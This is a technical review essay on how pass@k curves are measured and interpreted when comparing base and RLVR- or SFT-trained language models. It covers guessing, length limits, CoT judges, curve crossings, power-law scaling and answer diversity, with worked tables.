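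A single opening word can change a model's pass@k. Zhang and colleagues forced a starting model to begin every answer with "Alright", as its RLVR-trained version did. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and pass@16 from 30.0% to 35.0%. The trained model scored 19.3% and 40.0%, so the opening word recovered about a third of the gain at k = 1 and half of it at k = 16.

These effects are fairly cheap to test:

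- Re-score the stored answers of both models with a second extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, count unreadable answers as wrong, and recompute the whole curve from the new counts.
- Run the starting model with several prompts, including no template, a few worked examples and the trained model's usual opening.

If most of the gain disappears, the fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to present its answers or when to start reasoning, which may still be useful to someone who needs that format.

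### Answers that run out of room

A model gets no credit for a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 in a mode with long written reasoning. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 84% to 90% of the responses were cut off. Raising the limit to 65,536 reduced this to between 9% and 18%. With the same weights, pass@1 rose from 10.5% to 75.4% for one model and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the other. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%.

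Fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, so a shared token limit can affect the two models differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's averaged 6,504, with a limit of 8,192. The evaluator should report the share of each model's answers that hit the limit and repeat the comparison with a higher limit. Dropping unfinished answers is a poor substitute because harder problems tend to need longer answers and would lose more samples.

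### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A mathematics checker that compares only final answers accepts lucky guesses. This rarely matters at k = 1, but if a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%.

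On GSM8K, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one valid derivation for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with a valid derivation for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right when asked for the answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The starting model had solved 7 of the hard ones. One was ambiguous, and 5 of the other 6 had a valid derivation. The trained model had a valid derivation for 4 of 6.

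These checks are good evidence that the starting models could solve most of the GSM8K problems credited to them. The AIME sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, since 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The checks also required only one valid derivation per problem. If 4 of a problem's 128 samples have the correct answer but only one of those has a valid derivation, the problem passes, but its estimated pass@32 is 69% if all four count as correct and 25% if only the valid one does.

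*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check of randomly chosen outputs, in which most correct answers had valid reasoning, particularly at larger k. This is compatible with the guesses that Wu and colleagues found, which were the extra successes that appeared only after more than a thousand attempts. A random sample of correct answers contains few of these, because most correct answers come from easier problems.

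Code has a related problem, because a wrong program can pass if it fails only on inputs that no test covers. This can happen on HumanEval, which has few tests per problem. Yue and colleagues argue that passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible. That is reasonable for a thorough set of tests, but a serious attempt can also be wrong and pass a weaker set. If 1% of a model's samples for a problem are wrong programs that pass, pass@100 will credit the problem 63% of the time even if the model never writes a correct one. The obvious remedy is to run the accepted programs on more tests.

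### CoT-Pass@k and its judge

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@k, which requires both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only the answers that meet both conditions. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times. Wen and colleagues report results for three rules, which accept a chain of thought if at least one, a majority, or all of its judgments were favorable.

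"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it as k grew. On CoT-Pass@k, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The paper concludes that many of the starting model's successes at large k were lucky answers, and that RLVR had improved the trained model's reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model solved most problems within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

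This result depends on the judge. Taşaltı and colleagues tested it and two larger judges on 720 correct solutions and edited copies of them. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning should have lowered the acceptance rate, but all three judges accepted these copies about as often as the originals. The original judge accepted 90% of the unedited solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. The larger judges became much stricter only when the final answer was wrong, which the ordinary checker would have caught.

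Taşaltı and colleagues' test gives little reason to think that an approved derivation is sound. However, a single altered number may look like a typing slip, and the flawed solutions in Wen and colleagues' study may have had larger gaps. The judges do reject some real solutions. One of them approved 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models. CoT-Pass@k therefore separates some models, but it adds little on the newer ones. The average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older generation and 4.1 for the newer one.

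The judge's mistakes matter more at large k, since one wrongly approved guess is enough to count as a success. Suppose a model guesses the right answer 1% of the time without ever solving the problem, and the judge approves 30% of these guesses. CoT-Pass@k still reaches 95%, but at about k = 1,000 instead of the k = 300 at which pass@k does.

The starting model's prompt template may also confound the comparison. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B's scores change significantly with the template. A poorly suited template could worsen the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and a better judge would not correct for this.

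Anyone using a judged measure should publish the ordinary pass@k beside it and test the judge on solutions with deliberately damaged reasoning, as Taşaltı and colleagues recommend. Checking the rarely solved problems by hand is still worthwhile, because there are usually few enough to read.

### The choice of problems

A benchmark that both models nearly solve can't show much difference between them. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, 450 steps of RLVR lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 96.2% to 95.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500. On a harder test set, the same training lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Someone who looked only at MATH500 might conclude that training left pass@k unchanged at large k.

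If test problems were in the training data (contamination), a model can recall an answer without working it out. If the problems were in the original pretraining data, both models were trained on them, though fine-tuning may make recall more or less likely. If they were in the fine-tuning data, only the fine-tuned model benefits. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of their AIME test problems from the fine-tuning set. Problems published after the starting model was trained are safer, so Wen and colleagues give more weight to AIME 2025.

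Guessing succeeds most often when there are few possible answers. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10, or 0.94. The same calculation gives these values for other answer sets.

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

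*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example with 30 possible answers. The starting model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would have too. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so the last row applies to a model that guesses evenly over all of them. Real models don't guess evenly, so their chance of hitting the right number may be much higher or lower.

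Guessing can even produce the pattern behind the typical diversity claim. A model that knows nothing about a four-option test might always give the same answer to a given question. If it is right on a quarter of the questions, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 25%. If, after fine-tuning, it picks an option at random on each attempt, its pass@1 stays at 25% but its pass@10 rises to 94%. Its answers have become more varied, but it hasn't learned to solve anything. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests, which is sensible when k is large.

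### What to report with the curves

Besides n, the number of problems and the intervals, a reader needs to know:

- the temperature and top-p for each model, how the evaluator chose them, and how the curves change at other temperatures;
- the exact prompt and template for each model, and the starting model's results with at least one alternative;
- the length limit and the share of each model's answers that reached it;
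- how the checker finds and compares answers, or how thorough its unit tests are, with the results of any second checker;
- how many rarely solved problems someone checked by hand, and how many had a valid solution;
- when the problems became public, whether any were in the fine-tuning data, and what random guessing would score at the largest k.

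## Reading a curve from small k to large k

Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its problems, where p is the probability that a single sample solves the problem. At fixed sampling settings, a model has one value of p for each problem, and these probabilities determine its score at every k. Fine-tuning can change the curve only by changing these probabilities.

Suppose one model solves each problem with probability p = 0.5 per attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, the first model scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5, because its extra attempts only repeat its earlier results.

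No model with a pass@1 of 0.5 can do better than the first or worse than the second. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give the general bounds:

pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

For k of 2 or more, a model reaches the upper bound only if p is the same on every problem, and the lower bound only if every p is 0 or 1. The upper bound holds because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. For example, two problems with p = 0.5 each have a pass@2 of 0.75. If one moves to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, average pass@1 stays at 0.5, but the pass@2 values become 0.99 and 0.19, so their average falls to 0.59.

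Real models usually score far below the upper bound. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) tested a starting model that had a pass@1 of 10.2% on olympiad-level mathematics problems. That pass@1 gives a bound of 35.0% at k = 4 and 82.1% at k = 16, but the model scored 22.4% and 39.2% because its success probabilities varied widely across problems. A reported score at or above the bound is a reason to check the calculation, since averaging p over the problems before applying the formula gives exactly the bound.

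The curve does not depend on which problem has which p. If training makes some problems unsolvable and raises an equal number of previously unsolvable ones to the values of p that the first group had, the curve does not change.

### Which problems count at each k

If p rises slightly on one problem, pass@k for that problem rises by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. The table gives this factor, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k, for several problems.

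| Success probability p | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 6.5 | 12 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At k = 1, the same change in p has the same effect on every problem's score. At k = 32, a small change in p has no visible effect on a problem that the model solves half the time, but raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on another problem adds 20 points to that problem's score. At k = 256, even problems with p = 0.03 score close to 100%, so raising p further adds almost nothing.

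When k is more than a handful, a problem with p = 1/k contributes about 0.63 to the average. A problem with a tenth of that p contributes about 0.10, and one with three times that p contributes about 0.95. For k = 32, these values of p run from about 0.3% to 9%, so pass@32 depends mainly on whether p has reached a few per cent and hardly changes between a p of 20% and one of 90%.

The measured size of an improvement can therefore depend heavily on k. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 on a problem makes the model reliable on it, which adds 80 points to its pass@1 but only 3 to its pass@32. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.03, success is still uncommon, but pass@32 gains 59 points while pass@1 gains 3.

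*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning with eight sampled answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10^−15 of 1. The paper concludes that most training updates go to problems whose pass@256 can no longer improve. That is somewhat too strong, since a problem with p = 0.005 has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%. Still, the measured curves fit the general argument. Between the 5th and 20th epochs of training, average pass@1 on two math benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

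### A worked crossing

Suppose a starting model has p = 0.1 on 80% of problems and p = 0 on the rest. After fine-tuning, it has p = 0.6 on 50% of problems and p = 0 on the rest. The starting model's pass@k is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^k), and the tuned model's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^k).

| k | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 0.487 |
| 9 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
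| 32 | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

The tuned model scores higher than the starting model through k = 9 and lower from k = 10 onward. It solves half of the benchmark within a few attempts, and then its score stops rising. The starting model's score keeps rising because additional attempts produce solutions to problems that it seldom gets right.

The crossing point is a poor measure of how much the tuned model has lost. If the starting model's p were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the tuned model would lead up to k = 19, although each model could still solve the same problems as before. The curves also don't show which problems changed. The 50% of problems that the tuned model can solve may all be among the 80% that the starting model can solve, or up to 20% of the benchmark may be problems that only the tuned model can solve.

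Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a formula that limits how often two curves can cross. Let F(u) be the share of problems on which the starting model's p is at most u, and G(u) the same share for the tuned model. The tuned model's lead at k is then

∫ k(1 − u)^(k−1) [F(u) − G(u)] du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight is the sensitivity from the previous table, and it moves towards u = 0 as k grows. Yang proves that the lead changes sign no more often than F − G does. In the worked example, the tuned model has a larger share of problems below p = 0.1 (50% against 20%) and a smaller share below any level from 0.1 to 0.6 (50% against 100%). F − G therefore changes sign once, so the curves cross at most once, and the tuned model cannot regain the lead once it loses it. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar limit for its own model of training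 and links the crossing to losses on the hardest problems.

### Common patterns and what can cause them

A benchmark with only two kinds of problem can produce all the usual patterns. In this example, the starting model has p = 0.30 on the easier half and 0.01 on the harder half. Each later row is a different result of fine-tuning.

| Pattern | p, easier half | p, harder half | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
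|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.01 | 15.5% | 63.8% | 96.2% |
| Gain at every k | 0.50 | 0.03 | 26.5% | 81.1% | 100.0% |
| Gain only at small k | 0.60 | 0.01 | 30.5% | 63.8% | 96.2% |
| Gain only at large k | 0.28 | 0.03 | 15.5% | 81.1% | 100.0% |
| Crossing, tuned model ahead at small k | 0.60 | 0.001 | 30.1% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| Crossing, tuned model ahead at large k | 0.20 | 0.03 | 11.5% | 81.1% | 100.0% |

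A gain at every k usually means that p rose on hard problems as well as easier ones. Some problems may still have got worse, because pass@k rises at every k if, for every level of p, the tuned model has fewer problems at or below that level. Zhou found this pattern with a variant of RLVR that keeps the model close to its original behavior on problems it rarely solves. Averaged over three training runs, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 69.1% to 73.0%. The pattern can also arise because the starting model often fails to finish its answers. One of the RLVR-trained models that Yang tested led its starting model by 26 points at k = 1 and 38 at k = 128, but the starting model had failed to finish 78% of its answers within the token limit.

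When the gain shrinks to nothing as k grows, training has typically raised p on problems the starting model already solved occasionally, with little change on the hardest ones. Skywork-OR1-7B, another model in Yang's tests, was 3.7 points ahead of its starting model at k = 1 and 0.1 points behind at k = 128, and the 0.1-point difference is well within the noise. The gain can also shrink because the benchmark is easy, which leaves little room for improvement at large k. On MATH500, ordinary RLVR in Zhou's experiment raised pass@1 by 40 points but pass@256 by only 1 point, from 96.2%.

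The fourth row of the table shows the typical basis for a diversity claim, with pass@1 flat and pass@32 up by 17 points. The success probability fell by two points on the easier half of the benchmark and rose by two points on the harder half. These changes cancel out in pass@1, but only the gain shows up in pass@32.

Pass@1 can also look flat even if the model gets worse on no problems. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.03 on a tenth of the problems and stays the same on the others, pass@1 rises by 0.2 points, which is too little for most evaluations to detect, while pass@32 rises by 3.5 points.

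### Where real crossings come from

In the more familiar crossing, the tuned model leads at small k and trails at large k. In Zhou's experiment, ordinary RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes such crossings to polarization, in which training pushes p towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated p during supervised fine-tuning from 100 answers to each GSM8K test problem, and found that the values increasingly gathered near 0 and 1 as training went on. They connect this polarization to falling pass@k through a bound based on the mean and variance of p.

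Zhou locates the loss in problems with a starting p between about 0.2% and 10%. The sensitivity formula points to the same range, but the paper's supporting counts are inconsistent. It reports an average of 654 lost problems in this range but only 201 in the whole diagnostic set.

In Yang's data, two RLVR-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell below their shared starting model as k grew, on 1,060 competition problems with a generous limit of 32,768 tokens. One led by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 at k = 128, and the other went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Training raised p on some hard problems and lowered it on others. The starting model solved two of these problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, but one of the trained models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none.

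When fine-tuning raises the probability p of solving some problems in one attempt but lowers it to zero for others, pass@1 can rise while pass@k at large k falls. If two problems start with p = 0.1 and end with 0.8 and 0, their average pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.4, while their average pass@128 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

For each of the two models, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success in 128 attempts before training to none after it. The crossings disappear when Yang removes these problems, which is unsurprising because the trained model did worst on them. Both crossings remained when the problems removed were instead the 33 hardest that the starting model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The trained models' answers are more informative. On the lost problems, the most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of their attempts, compared with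 32% on problems of similar difficulty that they could still solve. Nearly all of these attempts ended normally with a readable answer, so the length limit and the answer format don't explain the losses.

A crossing on a plot may be noise. Yang's test uses a confidence band for the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's, covering all values of k at once. To pass, the band must lie entirely above zero at some smaller k and entirely below zero at some larger one. At the token limits common in earlier work, only one of nine public RLVR-trained models narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Even clear crossings were hard to locate precisely. One appeared at k = 22, but the data were consistent with the trained model falling behind anywhere from k = 11 to k = 61.

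The token limit can also determine whether a crossing appears. On another set of 1,000 problems, the curves for the same two models did not cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of the trained model's. The crossing became visible at 16,000 tokens and statistically clear at 32,000.

A tuned model can also trail at small k and lead at large k, as in the last row of the table. Barakat and colleagues describe this as a known side effect of training methods that optimize pass@k directly. Raising the sampling temperature can produce the same pattern without any training.

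### What happens at very large k

For any p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 as k grows, so pass@k approaches the share of problems with a nonzero p. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives some probability to every possible text would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Language models give every text some probability unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, and so would a model with random weights. The limit is therefore useless for ranking models. In the worked crossing, a p of zero stands for a value too small to matter at the k in question.

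At practical values of k, the differences are still large. Pythia-160M, a very small model from 2023, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved any problem from a competitive programming set in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the same set with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The programming results are better evidence of ability because lucky guesses are much less likely there.

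Yang trained five versions of one model, four with RLVR and one with SFT, to test whether a modest number of samples can predict this end of the curve. The study fitted distributions of p to 256 answers per problem and used them to predict the curve at k = 4,096. Yang then drew 4,096 new answers per model for the 700 hardest of the 3,000 problems.

The prediction intervals at k = 4,096 were about 6 points wide, while every measured difference from the starting model was under 1 point. The fit predicted that the SFT version would trail the starting model by 0.3 points, but the SFT version led by 0.8 points, or 24 problems. The four RLVR versions fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096, though the confidence bands at that k still included zero. Even with that many samples, the order of two models may depend on a few dozen problems out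 of thousands.

### Why average success follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows the relation log c ≈ a·k^b, with a and b both negative. Each tenfold increase in k multiplies −log c by the same factor. The fit was good for most of their models and tasks but poor for some, notably formal proofs in the Lean language. When c is close to 1, −log c almost equals the average failure rate, 1 − c, so the failure rate also falls as a power of k.

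This seems odd because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slower decline is explained by how many problems have a p near zero.

A model usually solves a problem once k is a few times larger than 1/p. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the average failure rate falls only as fast as their share. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(β−1) for some positive β, the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−β), a power law. The exact calculation, which averages (1 − p)^k over the density, gives the same exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if −log c follows a power law at large k, the density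 of p must have this form near zero, under mild conditions.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then β = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% at k = 10 and 1.0% at k = 100. If p were 0.5 on every problem, the failure rate would fall to 0.1% by k = 10. With β = 0.3, which means many more problems have p near zero, making ten times as many attempts only halves the failure rate.

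Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. The curves for single problems fell exponentially, the average followed a power law, and the estimated values of p were concentrated near zero roughly as the explanation requires. The power law does not hold if the distribution has a different shape near zero. The average failure rate eventually falls exponentially too if every p is above some positive minimum, and it levels off if some problems have a p of exactly zero.

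If two models both follow power laws, the one with the larger β has the higher pass@k once k is large enough, however far behind it is at k = 1. Yang works out what would happen if fine-tuning changed every small success probability p by the same rule. If the new probability were proportional to p², for example, β would halve. A tenfold increase in k that cut the failure rate to a quarter before fine-tuning would cut it only to a half afterwards, and the tuned model would eventually fall behind as k grew. No single rule fits Yang's data, because problems with the same starting p had very different values after training.

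## Why a gain at large k is read as more diversity

Extra samples help little when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, but when it spreads its probability over several plausible answers, each sample is another chance to include the right one. Many researchers therefore treat pass@k at large k as a measure of diversity. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), for instance, compares three variants of a training method with average accuracies of 74.0%, 77.6% and 77.0%. Their pass@64 scores were 95.2%, 95.0% and 95.0%, and the paper concludes that their diversity is comparable.

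### The case for spreading probability

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with two problems. One model always gives the same answer to each problem, and is right on the first and wrong on the second. It scores 50% however many samples it draws. Another model gives the right answer to each problem only 10% of the time. It scores 10% with one sample, but overtakes the first model at seven samples and approaches 100% as more are drawn. When a model can't reliably pick the right answer, spreading its samples over several answers gives a higher score, provided it draws enough of them.

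How much a model should spread its attempts across different answers depends on k. Suppose a model can narrow every problem down to two candidate answers, and its top answer is right on 60% of problems and the other on the remaining 40%. With one attempt, it should always give its top answer. With two, it does best to give the top answer 60% of the time, which raises pass@2 from 60% to 76% but lowers pass@1 from 60% to 52%. With 32 attempts, the best split is almost even. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove more generally that the best model for k attempts has an upper limit on the probability it gives to any one answer, and that this limit falls as k grows. Their proof assumes that answers with more probability are at least as likely to be right.

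If the two candidates are equally likely to be right, varying the answer doesn't lower pass@1. Always giving the same one scores 50% at every k, while picking at random scores 50% at k = 1 and 99.6% at k = 8. The same applies to solution methods. If three methods each fail on a different third of new problems, a model that uses only one of them scores 67% at every k, and a model that picks among all three at random scores 67% at k = 1 and 99% at k = 4. In both cases pass@1 is flat, pass@k rises, and only variety has changed, so it is correct to read the gain as more diversity.

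Experiments support this too. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems to give final answers without written reasoning. Between the first and fourth epochs, pass@1 on test problems rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model gave increasing probability to its top answer, although only a small share of its most confident answers were right. Training with a loss that targets pass@k directly kept this confidence lower and improved the results at large k. Because the researchers changed the loss deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation. But when a model answers without reasoning, much of its pass@256 probably comes from plausible guesses, and spreading probability across several answers helps most when the model is guessing. The researchers also report gains from the new loss when the model writes out its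 reasoning.

Dang and colleagues estimated how much repeated answers lower pass@k. They worked out how often a small model gave each final answer to a GSM8K problem, then compared ordinary sampling with submitting the k most common different answers. Submitting different answers raised pass@2 from 57% to 76% and pass@4 from 67% to 83%. In formal theorem proving, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) found that models whose proofs used more varied tactics and premises generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

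### What "high-probability" means at k = 32

The usual claim is about a model's high-probability answers, where "answer" means a final result or a method, not an exact text. A 300-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only about two in ten million. But a huge number of different texts can end in the same result, and the probability of that result is the sum of their probabilities.

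An answer with a 3% chance per sample has a 62% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. At 1% per sample, that falls to 28%, and at 0.01% to 0.3%. So if fine-tuning raised the chance of a correct answer from zero to 0.01% on every problem in a benchmark, pass@32 would still be only 0.3%. A five-point gain would require something like an increase from zero to 1% on 18% of the problems. Truncated sampling makes very rare answers even less relevant, because it removes the least likely tokens at every step. Dang and colleagues, for example, kept at most 50 candidate tokens and discarded those outside the top 90% of probability.

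A clear gain at k = 32 therefore has to come from correct answers that the model gives fairly often, but that can still mean one attempt in fifty, with the other forty-nine all giving the same wrong answer.

### A bound on pass@k

Dang and colleagues relate pass@k to how unevenly a model's successes are distributed over a benchmark. Write f = 1 − p for the chance of failing a problem in one attempt. For k of at least 2,

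pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean of f)² + variance of p]^(k/2).

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Pass@k is 1 minus the mean of f^k, and f^k = (f²)^(k/2). Raising to the power k/2 is a convex function for k ≥ 2, so the mean of f^k is at least (mean of f²)^(k/2). The mean of f² is the square of the mean of f plus the variance of f, which equals the variance of p.

At k = 2 the bound is exact, because pass@2 is 1 minus the mean of f².

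As a model's answers become less diverse and one answer dominates on each problem, p moves toward 0 or 1, and its variance across problems tends to rise. For example, if the model gives its top answer 95% of the time, p is at least 0.95 on problems where that answer is right and at most 0.05 where it is wrong.

High variance in the bound does not imply low diversity. The variance is between problems, and it can be high simply because some problems are much harder than others. For example, a model can have p = 0 on a problem and still give a hundred different wrong answers to it.

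The bound also becomes very loose as k grows. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@32 is 50%, but the bound is 99.998%. When k is above 2, a higher variance doesn't always mean a lower pass@k, even between two models with the same pass@1.

| Model | Success probabilities | Variance of p | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 on 80% of problems, 0 on 20% | 0.01 | 20% | 35% | 80% |
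| B | 0.1 on 80% of problems, 0.6 on 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 32% | 97% |

Model B has four times the variance, but its pass@32 is far higher because p is above 0 on every problem. Dang and colleagues write that the rise in variance during fine-tuning directly explains the drop in pass@k. The bound alone supports this explanation only at k = 2.

### Fine-tuning runs and averaged weights

Their experiments are more persuasive. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased math problems and tested it on GSM8K. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. They also measured the variety of 100 answers per problem in three ways:

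- the share of final answers that were different;
- the share of different sequences of arithmetic operations;
- how similar the solutions were in meaning, according to a text-embedding model.

All three measures showed less variety as training went on, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem. But the measures include both right and wrong answers. A GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so a more accurate model will usually give fewer different answers even if its methods vary as much as before. Higher accuracy is a less obvious explanation for the reduced variety in operation sequences, but it could contribute because wrong solutions may well vary more than right ones. Some variety was probably lost, but the measures don't show how much of the loss was among correct solutions.

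Averaging the weights of two checkpoints, one from after the first epoch and one from later in training, largely repaired the loss. The averaged model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint, and it was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Raising the late checkpoint's temperature reduced the variance of p but made the average answer worse, whereas averaging the weights reduced the variance and made the average answer better. Since pass@1 also rose, the averaged model's gain at large k may come from better answers as well as more varied ones.

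Another of their experiments shows that diversity can fall while pass@k rises. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of reasoning problems and tested it on AIME 2024. Over five epochs, the share of distinct final answers fell, while pass@16 and pass@32 kept improving, though more slowly than before. Someone using those scores to measure diversity would have wrongly concluded that it rose.

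### Why reinforcement learning settles on one good answer

RLVR rewards every correct answer equally, so it's not obvious why it would reduce variety among them. Dang and colleagues study this in a bandit, a simplified setting where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Several good arms represent equally successful strategies for one problem and give a reward of 1, while a single bad arm gives 0.

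They analyze two training methods. REINFORCE makes a sampled choice more probable in proportion to its reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for RLVR, samples a group of answers and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

Suppose a policy chooses between two good arms with equal probability, and the update is deliberately large. After REINFORCE draws the first arm once, the split changes from 50/50 to 73/27. If it draws the first arm again, the split becomes 82/18. If it draws the second arm instead, the split becomes 39/61. Both arms give the same reward, so training has no tendency to return the split to 50/50. Once one arm is much more likely than the other, the split tends to stay that way, because the rare arm is hardly ever drawn and drawing the common one changes very little.

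Dang and colleagues prove that, with both methods, this always ends with one good arm taking all the probability if the updates are small enough and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, they show that if REINFORCE converges, the good arms keep their original proportions, so the penalty can preserve variety among good answers but not add to it. A good arm that starts out four times as likely as another is still four times as likely at the end.

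Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The training objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on how that total is divided among them. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO settled on the one that was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all three started equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself. But in the bandit, at least, every division of probability between the good arms earns the same expected reward, so the collapse must come from random sampling and the way the updates work.

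In the bandit, the probability of the bad arm goes to zero, so p approaches 1 and pass@k approaches 100% at every k, even though the model ends up with a single strategy. The loss of variety would lower pass@k only if the surviving strategy failed on some other problem, and the bandit has only one problem.

Lochab and colleagues give a reason why variety might matter on other problems. They prove that if some correct answers stop working, a model that spread its probability evenly over all the correct answers keeps the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. Their variant of GRPO, which rewards an even spread, raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 points and the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%. Pass@k and variety can therefore rise together, though a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the other.

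### Different changes, same score

Pass@k depends only on p, so it does not measure how a model spreads its correct answers across methods or its wrong answers across values. The table shows one problem before and after each of four possible changes.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2%, one method | 20 different values | 2% | 48% |
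| More varied errors | 2%, one method | 200 different values | 2% | 48% |
| More varied methods | 2%, four methods | 20 different values | 2% | 48% |
| Better, equally varied | 10%, one method | 20 different values | 10% | 97% |
| Better, less varied | 10%, one method | one value | 10% | 97% |

The two changes that add variety do not change the score. The two that raise the score do so by increasing p, and in the last row the model gives far fewer different answers than it did at the start.

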